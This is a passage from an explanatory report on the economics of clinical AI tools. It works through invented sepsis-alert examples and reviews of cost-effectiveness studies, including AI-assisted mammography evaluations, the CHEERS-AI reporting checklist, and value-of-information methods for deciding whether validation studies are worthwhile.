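The tool is equally accurate at both hospitals, but at a threshold of $100,000 per QALY it is cost-effective only at Hospital A. Hospital size also matters, because the software costs the same regardless of how many patients a hospital has. A hospital with 2,000 admissions and Hospital A's sepsis rate would pay about $157,000 per QALY.

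Compared with no tool, the ensemble looks like good value at $50,000 per QALY. Compared with the single model, which Hospital A could use instead, it costs an extra $20,600 and gains 0.12 QALY, or about $172,000 per extra QALY. To bring this cost below $100,000, the ensemble would have to find 22 more patients than the single model, for a sensitivity of almost 64%. At Hospital B, it would need a sensitivity of 71%. Fewer false alerts would also help. If the ensemble raised sensitivity to 62% and specificity to 92%, Hospital A would save $9,400 on alerts, and the cost per extra QALY would fall to about $93,000.

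### What the reviews found

*The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 48 economic evaluations published between 2013 and 2023. Two thirds of the AI tools evaluated were for diagnosis and about a quarter were for risk prediction. Only 16% of the evaluations were based on trials or studies of a tool in use. The other 84% used models to simulate costs and outcomes.

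Of 46 main results expressed in QALYs, 41 (89%) were favourable: 26 showed savings and 15 showed a cost per QALY below the study's own threshold. The typical effect was small, with a median gain of 0.006 QALY per person (about two days in full health) and a median saving of $26.

The choice of comparator may account for some of this success. Net monetary benefit was $665 lower (95% confidence interval $174 to $1,157) when researchers compared a tool with the best alternative rather than usual care. The median benefit was only $212. More than a third of the simulation studies did not compare the tool with the best alternative. Net monetary benefit was $248 higher in commercially funded evaluations than in publicly funded ones. Zhang and colleagues find this concerning, but the confidence interval runs from −$972 to $1,469, so the difference alone is not evidence of bias.

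Only six of the 50 datasets in the review allowed for clinicians who don't follow the tool's advice. If staff at Hospital A evaluated every alert but acted on only half of the true ones, the cost per QALY would double to about $92,000. Just 16 datasets itemised the cost of the AI. Only three of the 48 evaluations had evidence that clearly applied to a broader or different population, which is a serious gap because the same model can perform so differently at two hospitals.

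*Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) covered 19 studies from 2020 to 2024, about 79% of them simulations. Most found that AI was cost-effective or saved money. Exceptions included glaucoma screening in rural China, which prevented blindness but raised costs by about $1,464 for each case of one type of glaucoma prevented. Many studies left out the costs of infrastructure, maintenance, and connecting the software to existing systems.

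El Arab and Al Moosa also warn that many simulations assume that a tool's performance stays fixed, and argue that this overstates the benefits because AI systems learn over time. The reasoning seems backwards, since a tool that improved would be worth more than such a simulation predicts. Assuming fixed performance overstates the benefits if the tool gets worse, as the heart-surgery models in Britain did.

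The evidence had changed little by 2026. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* reports that most tools were cost-effective or saved money, but that many evaluations relied on assumptions, expert opinion or limited data from actual use. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, which covers gastroenterology, adds staff training, cybersecurity, cloud computing, legal liability and regulatory compliance to the list of costs that researchers often omit.

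### The CHEERS-AI reporting standard

Poor reporting makes these evaluations hard to check. CHEERS 2022 is a 28-item checklist for reporting health economic evaluations. Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence*, extended it to AI as CHEERS-AI. They drew possible items from two earlier reviews and invited 119 experts to score them in a three-stage survey. According to Avsar, Elvidge and colleagues (2025), in *OD44 Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards*, the checklist was extended partly because evaluations often reported little about the algorithm and its development.

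Few evaluations have used CHEERS-AI so far. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reviewed 18 evaluations of AI screening for diabetic eye disease. Seven used a version of CHEERS and none mentioned CHEERS-AI, though most predate it.

A reporting checklist can help readers see what a study left out, but following it doesn't make the study's assumptions right. The 19 studies that El Arab and Al Moosa reviewed scored between 21 and 27 out of 28 on the CHEERS 2022 checklist, although many omitted large costs. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that CHEERS-AI standardises reporting but gives little guidance on how to carry out an evaluation.

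### Two evaluations of mammography

Some of the most detailed evaluations are of breast screening, and two recent ones reach favourable conclusions for different reasons. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, simulated 1,000 women who have a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. They compared having two radiologists read every scan with having AI read every scan and a second radiologist read only the 30% with the highest AI scores.

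| Per 1,000 women | Difference with AI |
|---|---|
| Radiologists' reading time | −€20,703 |
| AI licence | +€20,840 |
| All screening costs | +€552 |
| Cost of treating breast cancer | −€59,872 |
| Total cost | −€59,320 |
| QALYs | +10.8 |

The cost of the AI licence cancels out the savings from shorter reading time. All of the net saving, and the gain in QALYs, comes from finding cancers earlier, when treatment is cheaper and more successful.

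The simulation probably overstates the savings and health gains from AI. Lyth and colleagues took detection rates from early results of the Swedish mammography trial and assumed that every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared between screenings. As a result, AI roughly halves the rate of these interval cancers in their simulation. The full trial later found that the rate was only 12% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. If AI found no cancers earlier, it would cost slightly more than using two radiologists, which a hospital with too few radiologists might still accept.

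Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, followed CHEERS-AI and simulated the British programme, which invites women every three years from age 50. They took the effect of AI on accuracy from another Swedish study, in which readers and AI assessed the same women's scans. Current practice is again two human readers.

| Strategy | Change in QALYs per woman | Change in cost per woman | Cost per QALY |
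|---|---|---|---|
| One reader and AI | +0.00019 | −£31 | Dominant |
| Two readers and AI | +0.00023 | +£73 | £317,423 |
| AI alone | +0.00009 | −£160 | Dominant |

The largest health gain, 0.00023 QALY per woman invited, is only about two hours in full health. For AI alone, the interval runs from −0.00077 to 0.00094 QALY, so it might do harm. Hill and Roadevin still give it a 100% probability of being the most cost-effective strategy at £20,000 per QALY. This makes sense because a loss of 0.00077 QALY is worth about £15 at that threshold, while the strategy saves £160. The conclusion therefore rests almost entirely on staff costs. In the simulation, keeping one human reader alongside the AI would prevent another 29 deaths from breast cancer per 100,000 women, but it is too expensive to be cost-effective at that threshold.

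The two evaluations also use very different costs for a radiologist's reading. Hill and Roadevin use £25.11 per reading, while Lyth and colleagues use €2.70, based on 29 readings an hour. This difference largely explains why replacing readers saves so much money in the British simulation and none in the Swedish one. A hospital's own cost per reading is therefore a good first guide to which result applies to it.

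False positives can raise costs even when a model misses fewer cancers. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, AI alone missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 for two readers, but produced 4,097 false positives. It gained the most QALYs but cost more than current practice, at 18,743 Singapore dollars per QALY.

### Is an ensemble worth more than its best member?

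None of the reviews and evaluations described here reports an economic comparison between an ensemble of models and its best single member. Such comparisons may exist elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues, for example, included only studies that compared AI with a non-AI alternative, so their review would have excluded them.

The closest case to combining models is adding AI to two human readers, which provides a third opinion. In the British simulation, this costs £317,423 per QALY compared with current practice. Using one reader and AI is cheaper and nearly as good. Compared with that option, the three opinions cost £104 more per woman and gain about 0.00004 QALY, or more than £2 million per QALY. The extra cost is high because a second human reader is kept, and another algorithm would cost much less. But the example shows how little an extra opinion can add when the others are already good.

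The cost-effectiveness of prediction models has to be estimated by combining accuracy studies with assumed costs, as in the example of Hospital A. Stacking models for deteriorating ward patients, for example, gives a small gain in AUROC, but converting that gain into QALYs requires knowing the alert threshold and how staff respond to alerts.

### Validation, maintenance and false alerts

The licence is often the smaller part of a tool's cost. In the British simulation, the licence cost £2.02 per mammogram, while computer infrastructure, governance and staff time for oversight cost £3.89.

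Local validation takes skilled staff. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that Stanford needed eight to ten months and 115 hours of staff time to audit two models for fairness and reliability. Yale's comparison of six early-warning systems took a supercomputer several days. Some of this work grows with the number of models, so a hospital that combines three models has more to audit and monitor than a hospital that uses one.

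Without these checks, hospitals can miss a decline in a model's performance. At the University of Pennsylvania, a model prompts cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients who are likely to die soon. During the pandemic it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, and it failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. The hospital system discovered this in a routine check. Scientific American quotes the oncologist who led the study as saying that many institutions don't routinely do such checks.

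False alerts use up staff time. At $50 per alert, the PPVs of 13% to 26% found for Epic's second sepsis model imply a cost of $190 to $385 per true alert. False alerts can also harm patients, for example through unnecessary antibiotics. Suppose each false alert in the invented example loses a patient 0.001 QALY, a tenth of what a true alert gains. The cost per QALY then rises from $46,000 to $62,000 at Hospital A, and from $129,000 to about $700,000 at Hospital B, where the harm cancels most of the benefit. An evaluation that ignores harm from false alerts will therefore be most misleading where the disease is rare.

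A hospital can reduce these costs by considering them when it chooses its alert settings. In *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, Rogers, Boussina and colleagues (2023) tuned a sepsis model separately for different groups of patients, because the frequency and cost of sepsis vary widely between diagnoses. They also examined how the model's value changes with how clinicians respond to its alerts.

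### When is another validation study worthwhile?

A validation study costs money and is worth paying for only if the result could change a decision. Value-of-information analysis quantifies the value of that information. In *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2023) define the expected value of perfect information as the net benefit a health service can expect to lose because it doesn't know for certain whether using a model does more good than harm.

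The same reasoning can be applied in dollars. Suppose Hospital A thinks the ensemble is equally likely to raise sensitivity by 2 or 6 percentage points. If a QALY is valued at $100,000, each extra true alert is worth $1,000, minus $50 for staff time.

| | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 6 points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra true alerts | 12 | 36 | |
| Value of buying the ensemble, after its $20,000 cost | −$8,600 | +$14,200 | +$2,800 |
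| Value if the hospital knew the gain first | $0 (it would not buy) | +$14,200 | +$7,100 |

Present evidence favors buying the ensemble, which has an expected gain of $2,800 a year for the hospital. If the hospital knew the ensemble's true value before deciding, its expected gain would be $7,100 a year. Perfect information is therefore worth $4,300 a year, and a study for this hospital alone is not worth doing if it costs more than the total of that amount over the ensemble's useful life. For 100 similar hospitals, the information would be worth $430,000 a year if the ensemble's true value were the same at all of them.

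If the possible gains are instead 4 and 8 points, the uncertainty is just as wide, but the ensemble is worth buying in both cases, so the study has no value. The usual sample-size calculations differ mainly in that they are designed to give a narrow confidence interval, whether or not the result could change the decision.

No real study gives perfect information. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* estimates what a sample of a given size is worth. Its example is a model that predicts death soon after a heart attack, built from the non-American patients in a clinical trial and intended for use in the United States. With a risk threshold of 2%, validating the model on 1,000 American patients would be worth 0.00101 true positives per future patient, or 806 true positives when scaled up to the number of heart attacks in the United States. At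 this threshold one true positive counts as much as 49 false positives, so the study would be worth as much as avoiding about 39,500 false positives.

Researchers have seldom used these methods for prediction models, partly because they are complex. *Decision curve analysis* suggests a simpler alternative, which is to calculate the probability that using the model is better than the other options, such as treating everyone or no one. If the probability is close to 1, there is little reason for another study, while a probability just above 0.5 suggests that more research is needed. This probability does not measure how much would be gained or lost by the choice. In the example of Hospital A, the ensemble has a 50% chance of being the better choice, but the hospital would need the dollar figures to see that a $50,000 study could not recover its cost within ten years.
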